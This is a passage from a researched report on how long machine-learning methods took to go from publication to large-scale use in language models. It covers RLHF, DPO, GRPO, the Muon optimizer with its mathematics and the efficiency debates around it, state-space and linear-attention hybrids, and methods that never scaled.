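| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 | The estimate of the expected reward |

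Large-scale use of RLHF had to wait for more capable language models. The first RLHF preprint came out in the same month as the transformer's, three years before GPT-3. The 2019 experiments worked, but they produced a GPT-2 that copied sentences more selectively, which was of little use. A commenter on the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, whose team the commenter credits with ChatGPT, turned to language models only after GPT-3's success. This is one person's recollection, though it fits the dates.

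InstructGPT was released 20 months after GPT-3 (May 2020) and 28 months after the first RLHF experiments on language models (September 2019). ChatGPT followed 10 months later. Before either release, OpenAI still had to recruit and train labelers, build reward models and get reinforcement learning to work on a model with 175 billion parameters.

RLHF's adoption lag is still about five years, including the long wait for GPT-3. Starting the count from GPT-3 would remove the delay that an adoption lag should measure, and nobody subtracts the years convolutional networks spent waiting for hardware and data. But the wait for GPT-3 reflects the state of language models at the time, so it is poor evidence that developers in 2017 were slower to adopt a useful training method than developers in 2024.

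DPO and GRPO had no such delay. A company that already ran RLHF had the human comparisons, the frozen copy of the model and the software it needed, so switching to DPO mostly meant changing the loss. GRPO removed PPO's value network and kept most of the rest. Both methods also saved money immediately, which made them attractive even if they performed no better than PPO.

GRPO also had the advantage that DeepSeek both invented it and was the first company to use it in large models, so no outsider had to notice the paper or trust its results. Junxiao Song, who proposed the algorithm, was also a core contributor to R1. Inventing the method in-house can't be the main reason for the short lag, however. OpenAI was also the first to use RLHF at scale, but that was five years after its employees co-wrote the first RLHF paper. Meta adopted DPO little more than a year after Stanford researchers published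 it.

PPO, like DPO and GRPO, replaced one part of an existing training process, but it is older. OpenAI published it in July 2017 as a simpler alternative to existing reinforcement learning algorithms. In June 2018 the company announced OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program trained with PPO. By April 2019, 21 months after the PPO preprint, OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, and its training run was one of the largest of its day. PPO's lag was therefore much closer to that of DPO and GRPO than to RLHF's, although the PPO preprint appeared only a month after the RLHF one.

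Batch normalization and residual connections were also adopted quickly as additions to existing networks, reaching large-scale use nine to ten months after publication. DPO and GRPO, which appeared eight or nine years later, took slightly longer. Most of the apparent fall in the lag from five years to one comes from comparing RLHF, a whole pipeline, with DPO and GRPO, which each replace part of it.

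### o1: large-scale use without a published method

OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek-R1. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the algorithm. The method reached large-scale use, but it has no adoption lag in the sense used here because there is no public description to count from.

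If o1's training resembled R1's, OpenAI used the recipe at large scale before a full description was published, and the lag would be negative. Outsiders can't check whether the training was similar. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting its reasoning models, describes sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring them with a grader and making the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO fits that description, but so do many other algorithms, and the guide covers customers' training runs on a later model than o1.

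OpenAI has released little more about o1's successors. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. Anyone using published papers to measure the lag between publication and use has to leave o1 out, even though its release showed other companies what reinforcement learning could do for reasoning before DeepSeek published a way to do it.

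## The Muon optimizer: from a 2024 blog post to a trillion-parameter model in 2025

Muon is a procedure for updating a network's parameters during training. Its developers worked in public from the start, unlike OpenAI, which kept o1's training method private, so almost every step of Muon's adoption can be dated. Keller Jordan announced Muon in October 2024. Nine months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon. Jordan published his full write-up, a blog post, in December 2024. Counted from then, the lag is seven months, shorter than for FlashAttention or residual connections.

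### What an optimizer does

Backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. This works badly when gradients differ greatly in size across parameters, because a learning rate that suits one parameter is far too large or too small for another.

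Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in December 2014, gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. AdamW, a variant from 2017, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has one of 10, m/√v is about 1 for both, so apart from weight decay, both move by about η at each step.

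### How Muon works

Most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, but Adam treats the entries of a matrix as unrelated numbers. Muon updates each matrix as a whole, in three steps:

1. It adds the new gradient matrix G to a decaying sum of earlier ones, the momentum: Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ, usually with μ = 0.95.
2. It approximately orthogonalizes the momentum, which gives a matrix Oₜ.
3. It applies the result as the update: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ.

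Any matrix can be written as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds a strength for each direction, called a singular value. Muon orthogonalizes a matrix by setting every singular value to about 1, which leaves O ≈ UVᵀ. According to *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025), this keeps the parameters from learning along only a few dominant directions.

To see how Muon differs from Adam, suppose the gradients have been steady and the momentum matrix has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). This matrix acts strongly on the sum of its two inputs, with a singular value of 1.9, and weakly on their difference, with a singular value of 0.1. Adam rescales each entry separately, so both rows of its update are (1, 1), and the update responds only to the sum. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which respond equally to the sum and the difference.

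Computing the singular values exactly at every training step would take too long. Muon instead scales the momentum down so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats a calculation called the Newton–Schulz iteration five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition changes a singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The values don't converge to exactly 1, but Jordan found that errors of up to about 0.3 did no harm and chose coefficients that raise small values quickly.

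Muon works only on matrices, so AdamW handles the other parameters. Jordan got the best results by also using AdamW for the input and output layers. A model "trained with Muon" therefore uses both optimizers.

### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon came out of *modded nanogpt*, a public contest to train a small GPT as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and stop the clock when the loss on a set of web text reaches 3.28. According to the contest's record table, Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on 4 October 2024. Jordan defined the optimizer in a post on X the same day. The blogger varunneal puts a later record, set after many further changes, at about 2.2 minutes.

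The contest gave outsiders a reason to trust Muon. An AdamW step takes less time than a Muon step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. The next 12 records, set by seven people, all used Muon. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Muon*, the project's code page, that the method learned over 30% more from each training example.

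The December blog post covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It did not establish whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, or whether the Newton–Schulz calculations could be distributed across a large cluster. Two months later, Liu and colleagues at Moonshot presented Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) followed in July, and two other Chinese companies then adopted Muon (*GLM-4.5*, 2025; *GLM-5*, 2026; *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The table uses the dates of the technical reports and estimates compute at six operations per active parameter per token.

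| Model | Developer | Date | Months after October 2024 | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot | February 2025 | 4 | 16 billion | 8 × 10²² |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 9 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 10 | 355 billion | over 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 16 | 744 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
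| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 20 | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but activates only 32.6 billion of them for each token. Its training took about 8% of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter as much as Llama 3.1. Neither run was near the largest of its day. Kimi K2 counts as large-scale use because Moonshot offered it in its Kimi chat app, which had millions of users. The nine-month lag therefore depends on the product criterion, as DeepSeek-R1's lag did.

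Muon is close to standard among large open-weight models, and may already be standard. In September 2025, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) still described Kimi K2 as the notable exception to the use of AdamW. Eleven months later, *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang et al., 2026) said Muon was "becoming the method of choice" for frontier language models. By then DeepSeek had also switched to Muon. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek changed the first layer of a later model's image encoder to make it compatible with Muon.

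### What Moonshot changed

Jordan's version needed a change to scale up. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, Muon learned faster than AdamW at first but then lost its advantage. Some parameters had grown so large that the 16-bit number format could no longer represent them accurately. Adding AdamW's weight decay fixed this, and Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW.

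Moonshot also adjusted the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of Muon's update is √(1/max(A, B)), so large matrices change too slowly and small ones too quickly. AdamW's typical update, before the learning rate, is between 0.2 and 0.4 for a matrix of any shape. Liu and colleagues scaled Muon's update to match:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

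For one of Kimi K2's 7,168 × 2,048 expert matrices, Moonshot's scaling raises the typical entry of the update from 0.012 to 0.2. The scaling made Muon much easier to adopt, because a company could keep the learning rate and weight decay it had tuned for AdamW. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's scaling as an option.

A further problem appeared only in larger models. While Moonshot was training a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention scores rose above 1,000, a level that often makes the loss jump or training fail. The company's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every update. If S is above 100, it multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √(100/S). For a head with a top score of 400, this halves both sets of weights and brings the score back to 100. *Kimi K2* reports that the largest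 scores stayed at the cap early in training, fell on their own after about 30% of the steps, and never caused a jump in the loss over 15.5 trillion tokens.

Other developers had to make their own changes before they could train large models with Muon. Zhipu orthogonalized each attention head's part of the matrix separately, and GLM-5's attention scores then stayed stable without clipping. DeepSeek normalized the queries and keys, so it didn't need QK-Clip either. DeepSeek also ran ten Newton–Schulz iterations instead of five, with different coefficients for the last two, which bring the singular values very close to 1. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes another mixture-of-experts model, reports that in preliminary experiments QK-Clip kept shrinking a set of key weights shared by all the heads until they approached zero.

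### How much compute Muon saves

Moonshot had a strong reason to do this work, because its own experiments suggested that Muon would halve the cost of training. Liu and colleagues trained dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute, which makes it 1.9 times as efficient. They fitted these curves to the results, with C in petaflop/s-days:

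Muon: L = 2.506 · C^−0.052

AdamW: L = 2.608 · C^−0.054

AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so its loss falls faster and the two curves converge. At the roughly 35,000 petaflop/s-days used to train Kimi K2, the formulas give Muon an advantage of about 1.4 times rather than 1.9. This estimate is rough because it extends the curves by four orders of magnitude and uses rounded exponents, but Moonshot's own data do not clearly support a twofold gain at full scale.

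Wen and colleagues at Stanford suspected that many claims of this kind came from poorly tuned baselines. Papers on new optimizers often took their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, as large a gain as many papers had reported for new optimizers. The researchers then tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. Muon and similar methods were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon still reached a lower loss but no longer did better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98% across ten of them, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. The researchers also predicted from a fitted curve that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

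Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings, so poor tuning does not fully explain Moonshot's result. Wen and colleagues also objected that Moonshot's scaling study tested only one ratio of text to model size, about 20 tokens per parameter. But even at that ratio, they measured a speedup of less than 1.2 times for their 1.2-billion-parameter model, so the disagreement remains.

Most other measurements are closer to the Stanford result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. Their modification, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant, raised the gain to between 20 and 30%.

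| Study | Parameters | Muon's efficiency relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 1.9 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1 to 4 billion | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |

Muon still gives large gains on very small models. In a version of the speed contest that counts training steps, AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Muon 3,325, according to the 2026 study, a ratio of 1.7. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon beat a tuned AdamW in pretraining at 60 million parameters. The contest was therefore good evidence that Muon worked, but it did not reliably predict how much a large company would save by using it.

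The best-supported gain for models with a few billion parameters is 10 to 20%. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of Kimi K2, which activates 27 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Stanford tests. DeepSeek says it uses Muon for faster learning and better stability but gives no figure for the saving. Even 10% is worth having on a run that costs millions of dollars, so Muon's adoption doesn't show that the twofold figure was right.

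### Whether Kimi K2 was a lucky fit

*Dion3* argues that Moonshot succeeded early partly by chance. Amsel and colleagues, who include Tri Dao, the first author of FlashAttention, start from two costs that Adam does not have. Orthogonalizing a square matrix takes arithmetic proportional to the cube of its width, so doubling the width quadruples the parameters but multiplies the work by eight. Muon also needs the entire matrix at once, whereas GPUs that each hold a piece of it can run Adam separately. On a model with 7 billion parameters spread over four chips, they found that the Muon update took 26 times as long as the AdamW update. (This excludes the forward and backward passes, which normally take up nearly all the training time.)

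They give three reasons why these costs were manageable for Moonshot:

- **Software:** PyTorch and Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large models, then stored parameters end to end in one long array and cut it into pieces. Most matrices stayed whole on one GPU. Later releases dropped this layout.
- **Model design:** Kimi K2 has many small experts and only one dense layer, so most of its matrices are small.
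- **Parallel training:** Moonshot placed different layers and different experts on different GPUs, which spread Muon's work across the cluster with little extra communication.

*Kimi K2* supports the points about design and parallel training. The model has 384 experts in each expert layer and one dense layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per expert layer and three dense layers. Moonshot divided both the layers and the experts 16 ways. The design substantially reduces the computation needed for orthogonalization. By the operation counts in *Dion3*, orthogonalizing one of the expert matrices takes about 47,000 operations per parameter, compared with about 215,000 for a square matrix of width 7,168.

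Moonshot had other reasons for these choices. It increased the number of experts because its experiments showed a lower loss for the same amount of computation, and it wanted a parallel setup that would run on clusters of different sizes. This supports the idea of a chance fit, but luck was only part of it, because Liu and colleagues had written their own distributed version of Muon. Their version gathers the pieces of a matrix when necessary and adds at most 25% to the optimizer's communication.

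Amsel and colleagues have an interest in making this argument, since they offer Dion3 as an optimizer that needs fewer resources, for companies without Moonshot's advantages. Zhipu and DeepSeek have also used Muon, for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, in training runs that took more than twice as much compute as Kimi K2's, so Moonshot was not alone in having favorable conditions. But both models are also mixtures of experts, and DeepSeek had to develop a new way of dividing Muon's work among its GPUs. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why Moonshot could adopt Muon within months than as a claim that others could not follow. A company training a large dense model in early 2025 would probably have needed longer.

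### Whether the lag starts with Shampoo

Muon descends from Shampoo, an optimizer that Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018. Shampoo also treats gradients as matrices, multiplying each one on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. If it used only the current gradient G = UΣVᵀ, its update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) · Σ · Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

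Without preconditioner accumulation, Shampoo's update is the same as Muon's without momentum. Counting from Shampoo's publication in 2018, the lag to Kimi K2 is about seven years, roughly the time the sparse mixture of experts took to become standard. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, and counting from their work would make the lag ten years.

October 2024 is still the better starting date, because Moonshot adopted Muon and not Shampoo. Shampoo's matrix roots needed 32-bit arithmetic to stay stable, which made them slow on GPUs, while Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration works in 16 bits. A 2022 optimizer that orthogonalized gradients without this iteration performed worse than well-tuned gradient descent with momentum in its own paper. The seven years reflect how long a promising family of methods lacked a version fast and effective enough for large language models,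 rather than how long companies took to notice one.

Adam is a useful comparison because it does the same job as Muon and came out ten years earlier. Google used Adam for the first part of training its neural translation system, which launched in September 2016, 21 months after the Adam preprint. Developers also used Adam to train the transformer in June 2017 and GPT-1 and BERT in 2018, so it was standard for language models within about four years. Muon's lag of nine months is less than half of Adam's 21, which looks like evidence that lags kept shrinking after 2015.

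But much of the difference comes from Google's schedule. Google started the translation project in September 2015, nine months after the Adam preprint, and launched it a year later. Residual connections reached users in the same product on the same day, but their lag is only nine and a half months because their preprint came out a year after Adam's.

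## State-space models, and methods that were never scaled up

Muon, like every other method discussed so far, ended up in large models. Many well-known methods never did. They have no adoption date, so any list of adoption lags leaves them out, which is one source of survivorship bias. State-space models have been partly adopted. Mamba, the best-known version, was introduced as a replacement for attention, but large models now combine state-space or related layers with attention, often using them for about three quarters of the layers. Capsule networks, neural ordinary differential equations and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks drew great interest from researchers but have little or no known use in large language models.

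### How a state-space layer works

While a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space layer instead keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, the state h, and updates it at each token:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t and yₜ is its output. The matrix A controls how much of the old state carries over, B controls what the new token adds, and C controls what the layer reads out from the state. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, a token's contribution falls to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens and to 0.5% after 50.

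An LSTM's updates have to run in order because each one applies a nonlinear function. The state-space update is linear, so two updates can merge into one:

h₂ = A(Ah₀ + Bx₁) + Bx₂ = A²h₀ + (ABx₁ + Bx₂)

A GPU can merge many neighboring updates at once, then merge the results, and so on. For 1,024 tokens this takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

Removing the softmax from attention gives linear attention, which has nearly the same design. The layer can then add up the products of keys and values in one matrix and multiply it by each new query. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that linear attention is a form of recurrent network and belongs to the same mathematical family as newer state-space models. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described networks in the early 1990s that stored patterns in a rapidly changing weight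 matrix in much the same way.

The table compares one attention head, whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, with a layer whose state has 128 × 128 numbers. Attention needs 256 multiplications for each pair of tokens. The other layer goes through its state about four times per token, to fade, check, correct and read it.

| Text length | Multiplications, attention | Multiplications, fixed state | Numbers stored, attention | Numbers stored, fixed state |
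|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 128 million | 66 million | 256,000 | 16,384 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.28 trillion | 6.6 billion | 25.6 million | 16,384 |

When a text is 100 times as long, attention needs 10,000 times as much arithmetic, while the fixed-state layer needs 100 times as much. Below about 500 tokens, attention needs less arithmetic than the fixed-state layer. At 2,048 tokens, the length of GPT-3's training texts, it needs about four times as much, and at a million tokens about 2,000 times as much. Developers therefore had much less to gain from replacing attention in 2020 than they do now.

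### From S4 to Kimi K3

The modern line of state-space models starts with S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in October 2021. S4 uses the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, computes them from the current token, so the layer can learn to retain a name and gradually discard filler words.

Models built only from such layers have stayed fairly small. Falcon Mamba, from August 2024, has 7 billion parameters, and in December 2025 lambpetros found no larger pure state-space model. Some other networks without attention are larger. RWKV (2024) released a recurrent model with 14 billion parameters, though a later version, which RWKV (2026) released in August 2026, has 7.2 billion. Developers have also made attention-free models with up to 72 billion parameters by converting trained transformers, but most of the learning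 took place before the conversion.

Hybrids, which mix fixed-state layers with ordinary attention, have grown much larger. The Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which combines Mamba and attention layers, in March 2024. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention published in December 2024. In October, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's refinement of Gated DeltaNet, in which each part of the state fades at its own rate.

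| Model | Date | Total parameters | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | early 2026 | 0.8 billion | 18 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | three in four | one in four |

The layer counts come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) for Kimi Linear, *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) for the small Qwen3.5 model, the Kimi model card for K3, and Alibaba's report for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers and reduces computation in the other 24 by restricting each token's attention to at most 2,048 selected positions.

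K3 counts as large-scale use because Moonshot offers it in its Kimi app. It is also close to the frontier. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among those tested. K3 came nine months after the Kimi Linear preprint, 19 months after Gated DeltaNet, 31 after Mamba, 57 after S4 and 73 after a well-known 2020 paper on linear attention.

July 2026 is a cautious end date, because Alibaba released its 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 flagship earlier that year. MiniMax, another Chinese company, released a 456-billion-parameter model with linear attention in seven of every eight layers in January 2025. But it returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025, so that first large release did not settle whether even MiniMax would keep using linear attention.

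Counting from the form that developers adopted gives nine months, as fast as FlashAttention or Muon. But that figure measures only how quickly Moonshot scaled up its own improvement to an existing design. Finding a fixed-state layer good enough to largely replace attention took five or six years. Similarly, RLHF took years to reach large models, while DPO, a refinement of it, took months.

Attention also kept improving. FlashAttention made it faster, and other changes cut its memory use. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, five of every six attention layers cover only the last 1,024 tokens (Raschka, 2025). Zhipu and Ai2 have now released hybrids too, but hybrids are not yet standard, and Meta's Muse Glimmer still combines local and global attention.

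### Why hybrids keep some attention

A fixed-size state has to overwrite or blend old information as the text grows. Gated DeltaNet reduces the damage by checking what the state already holds for a key and writing only the difference:

eₜ = vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜeₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, and eₜ is the error in the state's current prediction of that value. The number αₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and βₜ sets how strongly it writes the correction.

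Suppose a layer with α = β = 1 stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 20 under the key (0.6, 0.8). After the first step the state is (10, 0), so reading the second key would give 6, an error of 14. The update changes the state to (10, 0) + 14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2). Reading the second key now gives 20, but reading the first gives 18.4 instead of 10. Attention would have stored both pairs separately.

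Keys that don't overlap avoid this problem, but a 128 × 128 state has room for only 128 of them. A long document contains far more than 128 names, numbers and phrases that a user might ask about.

Simran Arora and colleagues measured the effect on language models in *Zoology*, a December 2023 paper. They compared attention with gated convolutions, close relatives of S4, and found that 82% of the difference in perplexity came from how well the models recalled information from earlier in the text. On a test of this recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

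Newer layers recall better, but Moonshot still found that a model needs some attention layers. *Kimi Linear* compares five mixtures of the two, trained with the same compute on texts of 4,096 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the validation text was of a different kind from the training text.

| Linear layers per attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
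| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Using three linear layers per attention layer instead of one changes quality too little to matter, and it halves the share of layers that must store every token. Going from three to 15 raises validation perplexity by 3%. The experiment probably understates how much removing attention would harm a model that reads long documents, because the texts were short and perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which need no exact recall.

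Hybrids can also outperform full attention. Zhang and colleagues presented Kimi Linear as the first linear-attention hybrid to do so in fair comparisons. They reported that it used up to 75% less memory for keys and values and generated output up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Alibaba reported a similar result in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), after training three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.81%, a hybrid with short-range attention 51.15%, and full attention 49.87%. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored lower than full attention only on one coding test.

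Hybrid models now usually have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that teams at Moonshot, Alibaba and Ai2 arrived at this ratio independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent results would be, because the teams could read each other's work. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next came out seven weeks before Moonshot's *Kimi Linear*, and Songlin Yang, the lead author of the Gated DeltaNet paper, also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*.

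### Capsule networks, neural ODEs and KANs

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced **capsule networks** in October 2017. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that a particular object or part is present. The vector's direction describes properties of that object or part, such as its position and angle. Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the next layer. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same face, the network gives those predictions more weight, repeating this adjustment several times for each image.

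Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, with an error of 0.25%, but an average of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6% on small color photographs. A single residual network had reached 6.43% on the same dataset two years earlier. Lambpetros blames the routing, which imposes a structure the network might not have learned by itself. The amount of computation was also a problem, since the number of predictions is the product of the sizes of two layers. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google reported that existing GPU libraries had no fast routine for the main operation.

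**Neural ordinary differential equations**, or neural ODEs, came from Ricky Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto in June 2018. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), which resembles one step along a path. Making the steps ever smaller turns the stack of layers into a differential equation:

dh/dt = F(h, t)

In a neural ODE, a numerical solver chooses how many steps to take. Training needs little memory, because the computer can retrace the path backward instead of storing every layer's output. But each step depends on the one before, and the number of steps can change from input to input, which makes it hard to use a GPU efficiently. The accuracy gave developers little reason to accept this drawback. On handwritten digits, the neural ODE had an error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network, although it used about a third as many parameters.

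Neural ODEs have failed to replace ordinary layers, but one branch of this work has reached large models for generating images. Flow matching, published in 2022, trains a differential equation that turns noise into an image, without running the solver during training. Stability AI used a closely related method for Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024.

**Kolmogorov–Arnold networks**, or KANs, are the most recent of the three. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues published them in April 2024. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a learned number, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. A KAN learns a separate function for every connection and adds up their outputs:

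ordinary network: yⱼ = σ(Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

KAN: yⱼ = Σ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

Each φᵢⱼ is a spline, a curve made of short polynomial pieces. "KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" reported good results on small problems in mathematics and physics. It also reported that KANs usually trained ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. GPUs are best at large matrix multiplications, and evaluating many different splines does not reduce to one.

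*KAN or MLP* (July 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks (MLPs) that had the same number of parameters or operations. The ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and sound, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. It is still early to call KANs a failure, since they are less than three years old and sparse mixture of experts took almost five years to reach its first large-scale use.

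### Whether fit with GPUs predicts adoption

Lambpetros argues that fit with GPU hardware predicts adoption better than small-scale benchmark results do. A method fits if it consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, moves little data to and from slow memory, and gives thousands of processors regular work in parallel. In this view, FlashAttention and mixture of experts succeeded because they fit the hardware, whereas KANs and pure state-space models did not fit it.

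The blogger made this argument in December 2025 about models released from 2023 to 2025, so the outcomes were already known. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* had already made the more general argument that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, but it also drew on past cases. Neither writer rated new methods in advance and then waited to see which ones developers adopted.

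Judgments of a method's fit depend on hindsight because the fit can change. Lambpetros recalls that sparsity was long "a dirty word" in high-performance computing, so a forecaster in 2017 could easily have listed sparse mixture of experts as a poor fit. It looks like a good fit now because engineers spent years writing software for it.

State-space models changed in the same way. *Scaling State-Space Models on Multiple GPUs with Tensor Parallelism* (2026) explains that Mamba-2, from 2024, rewrote the state update as matrix multiplications. Alibaba later wrote GPU code that runs the forward calculations of Gated DeltaNet two to three times as fast as a widely used earlier version. According to Kimi's launch announcement (2026), Moonshot had to build new caching software to serve K3 cheaply.

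Lambpetros listed what would prove the argument wrong, including a pure state-space model at the frontier. K3 is not one, because it still uses attention. But the blogger also described hybrids as niche because of their complexity, and K3, a hybrid, appeared seven months later. The blogger suggested that methods needing new GPU code take about two years to reach broad use. That estimate is a poor guide to first use, which took nine months for Kimi Delta Attention.

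The comparison with benchmarks is the weakest part of the claim. Small experiments showed weaknesses in all three failed methods: capsule networks did worse than an older design on photographs, neural ODEs only matched a residual network on digits, and KANs lost most of the comparisons at equal compute. Small experiments also identified methods that later succeeded. Residual connections worked on tiny images before they won the ImageNet contest, and Muon won a training-speed contest before Moonshot used it.

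Small tests are less reliable when a method's advantage changes with size. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, with ordinary attention in networks of four widths. DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 points at a width of 128, 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512, but higher by 0.10 at 1,024. A test of only the narrowest network would have suggested that linear attention could replace ordinary attention entirely.

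How well a method fits the hardware helps explain some choices that benchmarks alone don't, such as the adoption of Muon rather than Shampoo for very large language models. The evidence suggests that poor fit predicts delay better than it predicts failure, because engineers can improve the fit. They did so for mixture of experts and linear attention once large models and long texts made the methods' savings worth the work.

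## What larger datasets show, and why recent lags look too short

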